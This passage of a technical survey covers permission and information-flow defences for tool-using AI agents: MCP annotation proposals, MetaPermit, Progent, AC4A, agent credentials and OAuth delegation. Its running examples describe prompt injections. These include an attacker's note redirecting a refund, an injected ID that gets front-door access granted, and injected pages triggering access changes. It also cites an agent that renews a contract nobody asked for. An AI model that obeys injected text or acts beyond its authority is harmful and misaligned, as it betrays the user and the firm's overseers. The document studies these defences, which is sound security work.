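The existing annotations can't express the trifecta. None of them marks private data, and `openWorldHint` covers both of the other capabilities, so it doesn't distinguish a tool that brings in a stranger's text from one that sends the user's text out.

### SEP-1913 and its rivals

Changes to MCP begin as Specification Enhancement Proposals, or SEPs. SEP-1913, "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations", is by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, and it grew out of gaps the two companies found when they ran MCP in production. Its main idea is to label results as well as tools. Morrow's commit message for it appears in the discussion of another of his proposals, which he filed under his GitHub user name as SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*. The message lists these annotations for results:

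| Field | Subject |
|---|---|
| `sensitiveHint` | the sensitivity of the data |
| `privateHint` | whether the data is private |
| `openWorldHint` | whether it comes from the open world |
| `maliciousActivityHint` | signs of an attack |
| `attribution` | where the data came from |

A server could label each item in a mixed result separately, and a client could attach annotations to its requests to pass on what it has accumulated. Dumbris describes how the labels would spread. Sensitivity can rise within a session but never fall, true-or-false hints combine by union, and attribution accumulates. Written as assignments, with *o* for a new result, that is:

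- sensitivity := max(sensitivity, sensitivity(*o*));
- private := private or private(*o*);
- attribution := attribution ∪ attribution(*o*).

These are joins, like the one that updates the context label in FIDES. The proposal would bring Denning's method into an industry standard, but the provider would supply the labels and the client would not have to enforce them.

The scheme is less precise than FIDES. A true-or-false `privateHint` doesn't identify who may read the data, so a client can't distinguish the firm's accountant from a stranger. Because sensitivity can't be lowered, the scheme also doesn't allow declassification.

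The meaning of "session" has also become less clear. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July release removed sessions from the protocol, so a server can no longer use the connection to relate one call to the next. Only the agent application can now define where a session begins and ends, and it has to carry the labels itself. As with AgentGuard, a developer who starts a new session but keeps the old conversation loses track of what the agent has read. Annotations on requests would suit the new design, since each request could carry the accumulated labels, but they would also reveal to an untrusted server that the agent holds data worth stealing.

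SEP-1913 is not part of the standard; the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists it as a draft. The charter set up an interest group on 20 April 2026, with Morrow and Reichel as facilitators. Under the protocol's procedure, a draft has a sponsor but still faces a review and a decision, and it becomes final only when its text, a reference implementation and a conformance test are complete. The July release lists no changes to tool annotations. In that version, results can carry annotations only for the intended audience, the priority and the time of the last change.

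The interest group is considering competing proposals. SEP-1984 would add a larger set of annotations for governance and user interfaces. Three smaller proposals would add one hint each: `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`. Dumbris reports a March 2026 discussion of two more hints that would help with the office. `egressHint` would mark tools that can send data out, separating that risk from exposure to untrusted content. `reversibleHint` would mark effects that somebody can undo. Sending an email only adds a message, so `destructiveHint` doesn't cover it, even though the sender can't take it back.

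SEP-1862, also a draft, addresses a different weakness, which is that static annotations must cover a tool's worst case. A tool called `manage_files` that can both read and delete has to declare `destructiveHint: true`, so clients ask for confirmation even for calls that only read. Under the proposal, the client would first send the server the tool's name and the intended arguments, and the server would return annotations for that particular call. It would label a call that only reads as read-only.

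This would remove many pointless prompts, but the preliminary question is also a message to the server. If the coordinator wants to search the web for a phrase that contains somebody's salary, asking the search server to classify the call discloses the salary. A client would have to apply its confidentiality rules to the question as well as to the call.

### From hints to decisions

Microsoft suggests a way to use the existing hints with information-flow control, without waiting for new ones. It gives three example decisions, which do not cover the combination in the last row of the table.

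| `readOnlyHint` | `openWorldHint` | `destructiveHint` | Decision | Office tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | no meaning | allow | read_payroll |
| true | true | no meaning | allow only if all arguments are public | search_web |
| false | either | true | ask the user | change_access |
| false | either | false | none suggested | send_email |

The condition in the second row closes the gap that search queries leave in the original Rule B, but the annotations can't supply that condition. The client needs a label for each argument, so it also has to track what the agent has read.

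Microsoft proposes that the client infer labels for results. The client assumes that every argument may flow into the result, and it labels results from open-world tools as untrusted and those from tools that require authentication as private. The last inference is a reasonable guess, since few services put public information behind a login. But send_email also requires a login, so its delivery receipt would be labeled private. If arguments inherit the context label, as in the basic version of FIDES, the coordinator couldn't search the web after sending its first email.

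The omitted combination includes sending email, the office's main sink. An email only adds a message, so an honest provider can set `destructiveHint` to false. The client then needs its own rule, and the obvious choice is to require public arguments for an open-world writing tool, as for an open-world search. The definition of "destructive" also causes trouble with `change_access`. Its provider should mark it destructive because it can remove rights as well as grant them. But if the provider split it into two tools, the one that creates new accounts would only add things, and Microsoft's third row would no longer send an attacker's new account to the user for review.

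### The office with annotations alone

Suppose now that the firm keeps no labels of its own for tools and relies entirely on the four hints. Rule A still needs a trust level for each agent, which the firm has to supply because MCP's annotations describe only tools. The remaining inputs need a translation, and the closest one is probably this:

- required(*t*) is high if *t* is destructive and not read-only, and low otherwise;
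- sensitivity(*o*) is high if *o* comes from a tool that is read-only and closed-world, and low otherwise;
- *t* is an external sink if it is open-world.

The second line treats everything an agent reads inside the firm as confidential. This works here only because read_payroll is the office's only internal reading tool. If the firm added a tool that reads the lunch menu, Rule B would treat the menu as confidential too.

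The table shows Rules A and B first with honest annotations, then with no annotations, in which case the defaults apply. The last column follows Microsoft's examples, also with honest annotations. The final row is new.

| Situation | Rules A and B, honest annotations | Rules A and B, defaults only | Microsoft's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The travel agent calls read_payroll | allowed | denied | allowed |
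| The coordinator emails a payroll summary to the accountant | denied | allowed | none suggested |
| An injected web page makes the coordinator call change_access | allowed | allowed | asks the user |
| The travel agent asks the coordinator for wider access, and the coordinator calls change_access | allowed | allowed | asks the user |
| The travel agent emails a hotel to book a room | allowed | denied | none suggested |
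| The coordinator finds a venue on the web and emails the details to a client | allowed | allowed | none suggested |
| The coordinator reads the payroll and emails a headcount to the caterer | denied | allowed | none suggested |
| The coordinator reads the payroll and puts a salary into a web search | denied | allowed | denied |

The first row is a serious failure even though the provider's labels are correct. Reading the payroll changes nothing and contacts no outside system, so Rule A lets the low-trust travel agent read the salaries. MCP's hints describe effects, so they are a rough substitute for the impact level, but they have no field for data sensitivity.

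The column for defaults shows what happens when tools have no annotations. Every tool counts as destructive, so Rule A stops the travel agent from using any of them. Yet Rule B never applies, because an unlabelled read_payroll counts as open-world and the translation looks for private data only in closed-world tools. The coordinator could therefore email the whole payroll to anybody. The defaults account for the damage a tool might do, but not for the private data it might reveal. The firm could instead treat every result as highly sensitive unless the tool is known to be read-only and open-world, but then an agent with unlabelled tools could make only one call before Rule B denied all the rest.

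A better fix is for the firm to label read_payroll as highly sensitive itself, have Rule A require high trust for it, and take the other values from the providers. The firm then has to label tools by hand again, but only those whose results it would not want leaked.

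## Permission decided from the user's task instead of standing labels

None of the labels so far depends on what the user asked for, which is a problem when the same tool call is right for one request and wrong for another. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks her agent to refund Bob an overpayment of $1,500. The agent reads her transaction history to find the payment. One entry comes from an attacker, Eve, who imitates Alice in a note and tells the agent to send the $1,500 to Eve.

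The agent would use the same tool, send_money, for either payment. It has read the same transaction list in both cases, so the context label is also the same. A rule that only compares labels must allow both payments or deny both. The operator could add a list of approved payees, but the list would need an entry for everyone Alice might want to pay.

Ji and colleagues found a related problem in CaMeL, a defence that fixes the sequence of tool calls from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. In their test, a homeowner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door and said her ID was in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned two calls, one to read the message and one to grant access. But an attacker had added text to the message with a different ID. The agent made both calls as planned but used that ID in the second, which gave the attacker access.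 Ji and colleagues don't report whether CaMeL's separate data-flow policies, which might have stopped the call, were active.

A strict integrity rule would have stopped it. The office's Rule C, for instance, denies high-impact calls once the agent has read untrusted content. But the daughter's real ID arrives in the same message, so the rule would also block what the owner asked for. It would block Alice's refund too, because the agent has to read a list that Eve can write to.

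### Least privilege for each task

A system can instead derive an agent's permissions from the user's task, allowing only what the task requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces this ideal to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. Companies settled for roles because nobody could reset an employee's permissions before every task. An agent's task arrives as text that a program can read, so a system can compute new permissions each time.

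Agents don't reliably limit themselves to the privileges a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30 per cent of cases when a less powerful one would have been enough.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured how well task-scoped permissions work when they are correct. The experiment used five small models and 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. Hagverdiyev recorded each model's next request after it read an injected instruction, then submitted the same request under different credentials. Harmful requests ran in 8.9 to 37.8 per cent of valid decisions under broad credentials, depending on the model. None ran under credentials limited to the task, and the service did not refuse any request that the task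 permitted.

However, Hagverdiyev supplied the permitted actions for each scenario in advance. Unsurprisingly, a program can refuse whatever is missing from a correct list. Getting that list from a sentence of ordinary English is difficult, and the following systems differ most in how they do it.

### MetaPermit: five questions about every call

MetaPermit, published in September 2026, uses a language model to describe each proposed tool call and an ordinary program to decide whether to permit it. The model receives the user's request, the tool's description, the proposed arguments and the results of earlier tool calls, and assigns a value to each of five attributes.

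| Attribute | Possible values | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Action | true, false | Does the user want something done, or only a conversation? |
| Clarity | clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible | Can the model tell what the user wants? |
| Risk | high, low | Could the action cause irreversible harm or disclose private data? |
| Tool alignment | direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned | Does this tool serve the user's goal? |
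| Input alignment | aligned, misaligned | Does the request justify these arguments? |

The program compares these values with an ordered list of rules and applies the first one that matches:

1. Deny if the user has not asked for an action.
2. Deny if the request is incomprehensible.
3. Deny if the tool is misaligned.
4. Deny if the arguments are misaligned.
5. Deny if the request is ambiguous and the risk is high.
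6. Deny if the risk is high and the tool is only supporting.
7. Allow if the risk is low.
8. Allow if the request is clear and the tool is direct or a prerequisite.
9. Deny everything else.

The rules allow eight of the 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 96 combinations of values. If the program can't read the model's output, it denies the call.

For the payment to Eve, the model should find that Alice wants an action, her request is clear, the risk is high and send_money directly serves her goal. But Alice asked to refund Bob, so the arguments are misaligned with her request and rule 4 denies the call. The payment to Bob differs only in that its arguments are aligned, and rule 8 allows it. None of the rules mentions refunds, Bob or banking, so the operator doesn't need a new rule for each new kind of request.

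After a denial, MetaPermit returns the reason to the agent in place of a tool result, so the agent can try something else. Ma and colleagues tested this on 70 attacked tasks that had triggered denials. The agent completed 60.00 per cent of them with full explanations, 52.86 per cent with a generic "denied" message and 50.00 per cent with no message. The explanations probably help, but the largest difference is seven tasks, so the test is too small to show how much.

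### Completion and attack rates

The main evaluation used 157 user tasks, 97 from four AgentDojo suites and 60 from three AgentDyn suites. AgentDyn extends AgentDojo with more open-ended work, and its third-party instructions are sometimes useful to the task. Ma and colleagues paired the tasks with attack goals and phrased each attack in five ways, which made 7,545 cases. They ran every case on two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and MiniMax-M2.7, and each model served as both the agent and the judge of attributes.

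Each cell below gives the percentage of user tasks completed under attack, followed by the attack success rate.

| Suite | Qwen3-235B, undefended | Qwen3-235B, MetaPermit | MiniMax-M2.7, undefended | MiniMax-M2.7, MetaPermit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 65.18 / 11.25 | 77.11 / 0 | 82.64 / 0.89 | 82.14 / 0 |
| Slack | 67.43 / 48.76 | 50.10 / 0 | 50.67 / 8.19 | 42.09 / 0 |
| Travel | 54.43 / 26.71 | 69.57 / 0 | 43.00 / 2.86 | 42.14 / 0.86 |
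| Banking | 70.56 / 36.39 | 65.00 / 0 | 74.17 / 8.05 | 66.53 / 0 |
| Shopping (AgentDyn) | 45.11 / 27.67 | 9.33 / 0 | 31.44 / 0.67 | 16.67 / 0 |
| Daily life (AgentDyn) | 61.00 / 47.10 | 14.80 / 0 | 54.80 / 4.60 | 35.60 / 0 |
| GitHub (AgentDyn) | 69.11 / 28.78 | 19.22 / 0 | 54.45 / 1.89 | 29.67 / 0 |
| All cases | 62.37 / 26.49 | 50.13 / 0 | 62.77 / 2.85 | 53.92 / 0.08 |

The Qwen results are better evidence of protection, because MiniMax resists most of these attacks without a defence. The 0.08 per cent for MiniMax is six cases. Ma and colleagues examined them and found that the attacker's text appeared only in the model's written reasoning and that no malicious call was executed.

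MetaPermit's effect on task completion varies widely between suites. In the workspace and travel suites, Qwen completed more tasks with MetaPermit than without it, presumably because injections often diverted the undefended agent. In the AgentDyn suites, its completion rate fell from 45–69 per cent to 9–19 per cent. The average over all cases hides much of this drop because the workspace suite accounts for 2,800 of the 7,545 cases. If each suite counts equally, Qwen's completion rate falls from 61.8 to 43.6 per cent.

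AgentDyn is probably a better guide to a new deployment than AgentDojo, since Ma and colleagues derived the five attributes from AgentDojo's tasks. They prompt the model to mark an argument as misaligned if it appears only in tool results and the request doesn't need it. This rule suits Alice's refund, but it may work badly when the task requires following somebody else's instructions.

The paper's headline improvement in task completion, "up to 109%", is relative to CaMeL on MiniMax. MetaPermit completed fewer tasks overall than the undefended agent on both models.

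### How consistent the decisions are

Ma and colleagues also claim that MetaPermit's decisions are 31 per cent more consistent than those of a model asked directly for a verdict. Using MiniMax, they submitted 50 queries 20 times each and counted the queries that got the same verdict every time. The share was 42 per cent with MetaPermit and 32 per cent with the model asked directly, so the 31 per cent gain is a difference of 10 percentage points, or five queries.

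MetaPermit returned both "allow" and "deny" for 29 of the 50 queries across runs with identical input, which can't happen with fixed labels.

The fixed rules keep some of the model's variation from affecting the verdict. The model returned the same five values in all 20 runs for only three queries. For another 18, the values changed but the verdict didn't, because different combinations of values can lead to the same verdict.

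The comparison may favour MetaPermit because the published prompts differ in more than output format, which Ma and colleagues describe as the only difference between the two set-ups. MetaPermit's prompt includes a warning that tool results may contain injections and a direction to ignore instructions in those results. The direct judge's prompt has no such warning. The better instructions could explain some of the difference in consistency and some of MetaPermit's advantage over the same judge in a separate test of task completion (29.25 against 12.75 per cent on Qwen).

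### Whether injected text can change the attributes

To get a call approved, an attacker needs a whole permitted combination of values, which is harder to get than a single "allow". Ma and colleagues add that retrieved content can't affect the action and clarity attributes, because these depend only on the user's request.

Their implementation doesn't enforce that separation. The published prompt asks for all five values at once, with the earlier tool results in the same input. Eve's note can therefore affect every value, including the two that should be immune to it. A simple fix would be to query for those two separately, without the tool results.

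Ma and colleagues tested the attributes with 95 malicious calls from the benchmark's attack tasks. They injected text that disclosed the attributes and the approval conditions and told the model to return permissive values. MetaPermit allowed none of the calls. The injection lowered the risk value in 16.8 per cent of cases, changed the action value in two cases and changed the clarity value in one. The three changes to action and clarity could be chance, since the values vary between runs.

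The zero is encouraging, but almost all the calls were easy to block. MetaPermit denied all 95 even without the injection, and when the injection was present, the tool alignment attribute alone was enough to block 94. Only one call depended on the arguments, as Eve's payment does. The test therefore provides little evidence about an attacker who uses the right tool for the user's task but changes the recipient.

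The injected text was also fixed. The paper includes no adaptive attack, in which a person or program keeps rewriting the text until a call gets through. Results were weaker with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Attacks succeeded in 1.50 per cent of cases overall and 5.83 per cent of banking cases, while the completion rate fell from 45.63 to 31.94 per cent.

The front-door example would be difficult for any model because the owner's request doesn't include the daughter's ID, which leaves no trusted value to compare with the ID in the message. If an attacker could replace her ID without adding any instructions, the message would contain nothing suspicious for the model to detect.

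### Progent: a temporary policy for each task

In Progent, a model writes a policy for the task and a program enforces it on each call. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use rules that can specify arguments as well as tools. For Alice's refund, a simplified rule might be:

```
allow send_money when recipient == Bob's account and amount == 1500
```

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, so the payment to Eve fails. Once the rule exists, the decision no longer depends on a model.

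An agent sometimes learns what a task requires only partway through. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs more tools. But one of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker, which would also require a new permission.

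Progent therefore checks every proposed change to the policy. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. Progent applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Any other change counts as an expansion and requires approval. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, does the comparison. Changing the recipient from Bob to Eve would need approval because the new policy would allow a payment the old one didn't.

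On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent and kept task completion at about the same level. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Only 6 per cent of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so asking a person about them would add little work.

However, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these tests, to simulate a careless user. The low attack rates therefore come from the policies the model wrote, not from the solver's guarantee. The initial policy without updates reduced the attack rate on AgentDojo to 2.5 per cent. Human review reduced it to zero, but the researchers assumed a reviewer who would reject any malicious address.

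*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that injected tool results may cause Progent to loosen its policy. The solver prevents this only if somebody reviews the expansions properly. Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks with automatic approval, including an automated search for effective injections, and report only marginal increases in the attack success rate. This is stronger evidence than MetaPermit's, which rests on a single fixed message.

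Progent would still not reliably protect the front door. If the initial policy lets the agent grant access to any ID because the owner didn't specify one, the policy already permits the attacker's ID. Progent would also treat a later update that restricts the rule to the attacker's ID as a narrowing, and apply it without the owner's approval. If the initial policy permits no ID, the owner has to approve any that is added, and would have to notice that the attacker's ID isn't the daughter's.

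### AC4A: permissions on resources

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the things an agent acts on, such as days in a calendar, instead of to its tools. Each permission combines a place in a hierarchy with an action. For example, a user can grant "read" on `Year(2026)::Month(June)`, which covers every day in June.

In AC4A, each application supplies a function that translates a call and its arguments into the permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted and allows the call only if none remain. The same permissions work for agents that use a web browser, where AC4A covers up the parts of a page the agent may not access.

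In a flight-booking demonstration, the user let the agent read the calendar for June. AC4A then blocked the agent's attempts to read July and to add an event on 29 June. The agent needed further permissions to book a particular flight and to read the user's credit card details. Sharma and Grossman present this and a tic-tac-toe game as case studies. They report no benchmark results or attack success rates, so it's unclear how well the approach holds up under attack or how often users would have to grant permissions.

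AC4A also leaves open which permissions a task should get. Users can choose them by hand or have a model suggest them. In a mode that Sharma and Grossman call "YOLO" and describe as not secure, the system grants whatever permissions the model infers.

For the refund, a bank could define a hierarchy of payees, and Alice could grant permission to pay only Bob. AC4A would then block the payment to Eve without relying on a model's judgment. But permissions last until somebody removes them, so the agent could pay Bob again the next day. AC4A also can't directly limit the amount, so the bank would have to define payments below the limit as a separate resource.

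### Combining task permissions with fixed labels

Ji and colleagues, and others who favour fixed labels, can object that a model's judgement gives no guarantee. Ma and colleagues largely concede the point. MetaPermit guarantees the same verdict for the same attribute values, but it can't guarantee that the values are right.

Requests can also be unclear without any attack. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the permissions a task needs can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. It recommends measuring false denials and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks.

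One way to combine the approaches is to require approval from both:

*A*(combined) = *A*(fixed) ∩ *A*(task).

If the model makes a mistake, it can block legitimate work, but it can't permit anything the fixed labels forbid. However, it also can't overturn the fixed rules when they wrongly deny a request.

In Progent's version, an operator can write permanent "generic" rules that take priority over the task's policy. A generic rule that forbids a call preserves the guarantee, but if a generic rule allows a call, Progent never checks that call against the task. An operator who permanently allows a tool should be sure it is safe for every request.

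Shi and colleagues also claim that the combined policy can't allow more than the generic policy alone, but this doesn't follow from their definitions. If no generic rule mentions a call, the generic policy blocks it by default, but a task rule in the combined policy can allow it. To get the full guarantee, the operator has to explicitly prohibit everything that must never happen.

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) proposes a finer division in a system called IntentCap. The user's request, workflow instructions, tool definitions and runtime environment each fill in only their own fields of a permission, and none of them can widen what the user authorised. If only the request may supply a payment's recipient, Eve's note can't change the recipient, even if the note deceives the model. Under the same rule, the homeowner would have to type in the daughter's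 ID, which is a small inconvenience for securing a front door.

### The office with task permissions

The table compares the original Rules A and B with MetaPermit's nine rules and with a combination in which both sets of rules must allow the call. It assumes that a user requested all the legitimate work and that the model infers every attribute correctly. The last row is new.

| Situation | Rules A and B | MetaPermit's rules | Both must allow |
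|---|---|---|---|
| The travel agent calls read_payroll while booking a trip | denied | denied | denied |
| The coordinator emails a payroll summary to the accountant | denied | allowed | denied |
| An injected web page makes the coordinator call change_access | allowed | denied | denied |
| The travel agent asks the coordinator for wider access, and the coordinator calls change_access | allowed | denied | denied |
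| The travel agent emails a hotel to book a room | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| The coordinator finds a venue on the web and emails the details to a client | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| The coordinator reads the payroll and emails a headcount to the caterer | denied | allowed | denied |
| The coordinator reads the payroll and puts a salary into an unrelated web search | allowed | denied | denied |
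| An injected web page gives a false address for the accountant, and the coordinator emails the payroll summary there | denied | depends on the request | denied |

MetaPermit's rules produce the decisions the firm wants in the first eight rows, but only because the table describes a model that makes no mistakes. The fourth row also depends on what counts as the request. If the system treats the travel agent's message as the coordinator's task, then the task requires changing the access rights. Ma and colleagues tested only single agents, so their results don't show how MetaPermit handles messages between agents.

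In the last row, MetaPermit should deny the email if the user typed the accountant's real address, but the model may accept the false address if the user only wrote "our accountant". Rule B denies the email in both cases.

Requiring both approvals stops every attack in the table, but the accountant and the caterer get nothing. The firm can fix the accountant's case with the version of Rule B that uses reader sets. The accountant's real address is on the list of permitted readers and the false one isn't, so the engine decides correctly whatever the model infers. The caterer's headcount still requires an exception, and if the firm lets the model grant it, protecting the payroll depends on the model's judgement again.

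## How an agent's trust level, role and scope are established

The office tables so far take the calling agent's identity and trust level as given. In AgentGuard, the agent's own program supplies both. If the travel agent's program declares a trust level of 3 instead of 1, Rule A lets the agent read the payroll and change access rights. Even if the vendor is honest, an attacker who takes over the program can change the number. The policy engine uses the trust level to decide whether to rely on a process, so the level must come from outside that process.

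### Identity, permission and good behaviour

Authentication establishes which agent is calling, and authorisation determines what that agent may do. Trustworthiness is a prediction about whether the agent will behave as its operator wants. People use "trust level" for all three, although evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

In an example from OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a correctly authenticated agent that processes invoices finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing the subscription commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. The guide concludes that having a credential to run doesn't give an agent authority for a task.

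A credential is even weaker evidence of trustworthiness. The office's coordinator keeps the same key, role and vendor after it reads a web page containing injected instructions, even though it may now be following them. AWS's *Design principles* recommends giving each agent its own identity and the minimum privileges for its job, but also warns that "the agent itself is not a trust boundary". An identity lets the firm limit an agent and trace its actions even if the agent misbehaves.

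### What can back a label

The usual remedy for self-declared labels is a signed credential. A separate program, the issuer, signs a record containing the agent's identifier, its attributes, an expiry time and a public key. The agent's software then proves that it holds the matching private key. If somebody changes the trust level in the record from 1 to 3, the signature no longer matches and the policy engine rejects the credential.

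In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) explain how to establish an agent's trust level, role and scope with existing standards. They require every agent to have a unique identifier and a credential that expires. They advise against fixed API keys, because anyone who copies a key can use it and the keys usually stay valid for a long time. They also prohibit showing credentials to the language model, so that a prompt injection can't make it reveal them. A hijacked process can still use its genuine credential until it expires, but it can't raise its own trust level.

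The operator can keep each agent's trust level and role in a registry instead of the credential, and the policy engine can look them up once it has authenticated the agent. For the office, the registry is a table with two rows. A demotion in the registry takes effect at the agent's next call, whereas a level in a signed credential remains until the credential expires or somebody revokes it. Agents must not be able to edit the registry, including through change_access. Another company's service usually can't read the registry, which is the main reason to put attributes in the credential.

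Whoever writes the registry entry can draw on a review of the agent's origin. OpenAI suggests a bill of materials, which documents the software behind an agent. Kasselman and colleagues have the issuer check the agent and its environment before granting or renewing a credential. The evidence can include measurements of the software, supply-chain records, configuration and statements from the operator. It can affect the credential's attributes and lifetime.

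Such checks could reveal that the travel agent's program differs from the one the firm reviewed. They won't detect bad behaviour that the vendor built in and the reviewer missed, or a prompt injection, which changes what the model reads but not the program.

### Five trust levels for MCP

*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a graded scale for agents and servers that communicate through MCP. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It is not a standard, and its stated expiry date was 14 September 2026. To motivate the proposal, Sharif cites a scan of 518 production MCP servers, 41 per cent of which had no authentication.

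Each agent presents a "passport", a signed record that includes its name, public key and trust level. A Trust Authority, which any organisation can run, issues the passport.

| Level | Requirements |
|---|---|
| L0 | none; includes passports that agents sign themselves |
| L1 | signed messages, and a passport from any Trust Authority |
| L2 | a passport from an authority that the receiver already trusts |
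| L3 | L2, plus signed tool definitions and a check that the holder controls the web address in its passport |
| L4 | L3, plus authentication in both directions, live checks for revoked passports and a security audit by the authority |

A server can set a minimum trust level and reject clients below it. Receivers must treat a self-signed passport as L0, whatever level it lists, so the travel agent couldn't raise its own level as it could in AgentGuard.

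However, the levels mostly grade how thoroughly somebody has verified an identity. A malicious company can own a web address and sign its messages correctly. Sharif says that a signature proves who wrote a tool, not that the tool is safe. Only L4 involves anything like an assessment of the agent itself, and the draft doesn't specify what the audit has to examine. If the firm treated L3 as "high trust" in Rule A, it would open the payroll to any agent that passed the identity checks.

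The draft's definitions also leave L1 nearly empty. L1 allows a passport from any authority, but another rule requires receivers to treat a passport as L0 unless its signatures lead back to an authority they trust. A passport that passes this test already meets the L2 requirement for its issuer.

A more serious problem affects agents that call other people's servers. A client's passport must name the address of the server it is calling, and for L3 the holder must prove that it controls that address. As written, these rules would require the travel agent's vendor to prove that it controls the firm's server, and an agent could reach L3 only when calling servers that the passport holder controls. Sharif presumably wrote the L3 rule with servers in mind.

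### How a token carries scope

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used framework that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. An authorisation server issues an access token, and the program presents the token to the service it wants to use. A simplified token for the office's coordinator might contain:

```
sub:        bookkeeper
client_id:  coordinator
aud:        office mail service
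scope:      send_email
exp:        ten minutes from now
```

The `sub` field identifies the user and `client_id` identifies the agent. The token works only at the service named in `aud`, and only until the time in `exp`. The `scope` field lists permissions, and each service defines what its own permissions mean. If the firm has given an agent a role such as "travel booker", the authorisation server can look up the role and translate it into scopes when it issues the token.

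An agent can easily request more access than it needs. Under *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the IETF specification by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for exchanging one token for another, a request for several scopes at several services covers every combination of them. If the coordinator requests "read" and "send" for both the payroll and the mail service, it is also requesting permission to send from the payroll service. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

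The token names both the user and the agent because either identity alone would cause a problem. If the coordinator had only the bookkeeper's identity, the payroll service couldn't distinguish it from the bookkeeper. Rule A would have no agent to check, and the log would show that the bookkeeper had read the salaries. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. They call it delegation when the agent keeps its own identity and the token records whom the agent represents.

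If the coordinator had only its own identity, it would need enough access to serve everyone in the office. A trainee could then ask it for the payroll, and the payroll service would receive a request from a trusted agent. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, with an employee rather than an attacker making the request.

Some agents work without a user, such as those that run on a nightly schedule. Kasselman and colleagues let these agents obtain tokens on their own behalf. No user's permissions limit such an agent, so its own scope has to be narrow.

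### From the user to the coordinator to the travel agent

Suppose the trainee asks the coordinator to arrange a trip, and the coordinator passes the job to the travel agent. The firm doesn't allow the trainee to email outsiders. If *P*(*x*) is the set of tools that *x* may use, the travel agent's effective permission for this job should be

*P*(trainee) ∩ *P*(coordinator) ∩ *P*(travel agent).

| Tool | Trainee | Coordinator | Travel agent | All three |
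|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_payroll | no | yes | no | no |
| search_web | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| send_email | no | yes | yes | no |
| change_access | no | yes | no | no |

With token exchange, the job could run like this:

1. The trainee signs in and approves the request. The authorisation server gives the coordinator a token whose scope is *P*(trainee) ∩ *P*(coordinator), which contains only search_web.
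2. The coordinator asks for a token for the travel agent. It submits the token from step 1 as proof of whom the work is for, along with a token that identifies the travel agent.
3. The server removes anything the travel agent may not do. The new token names the trainee as the user, the travel agent as the current actor and the coordinator as an earlier actor.
4. The travel agent searches for hotels. When it tries to email one, the mail service refuses because the token doesn't include send_email.

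The travel agent can email hotels when it works for the bookkeeper, who may contact outsiders. It still can't read the payroll, even though both the bookkeeper and the coordinator can. The coordinator's permissions don't further limit the travel agent's access in this example, but the formula includes them because an agent shouldn't be able to pass on access it doesn't have.

The same calculation blocks the travel agent's request for wider access. When the travel agent asks the coordinator to call change_access, the coordinator should exchange the token that came with the request instead of its own. Since the travel agent's token can't include change_access, the new token can't either. The request is blocked even if the user is the owner, who may change access rights personally.

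### Where delegation chains break

The specification doesn't require the intersection, so the authorisation server has to apply it as a policy. Jones and colleagues say that a new token might have a narrower scope than the old one and suggest using scopes to limit abuse, but a server that issues an equally broad token at every step still complies with the specification.

The receiving service cannot make up for this by reading the chain, because the specification requires it to consider only the token's main fields and the current actor when it decides on access. Earlier actors are "informational only". If the authorisation server fails to remove change_access in the office example, the current actor will be the coordinator, and the service must ignore the travel agent behind it. In the smart-lock case, by contrast, SEAgent denied the call because of an agent further back.

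Cancelling access is also harder than granting it. Under the specification, an exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so if the firm cancels the trainee's token, the travel agent's token may keep working until it expires. This is a good reason to make delegated tokens last minutes instead of days.

Several people have written drafts to fill these gaps. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that there are no common rules for preserving, extending and validating a chain over several exchanges, and propose six ways to do it. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that there is also no consistent way to indicate what type of entity an actor is. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues is further along, since an IETF working group had adopted it by September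 2026 and replaced it with its own version. Adoption commits the group to working on the text but doesn't make it a standard.

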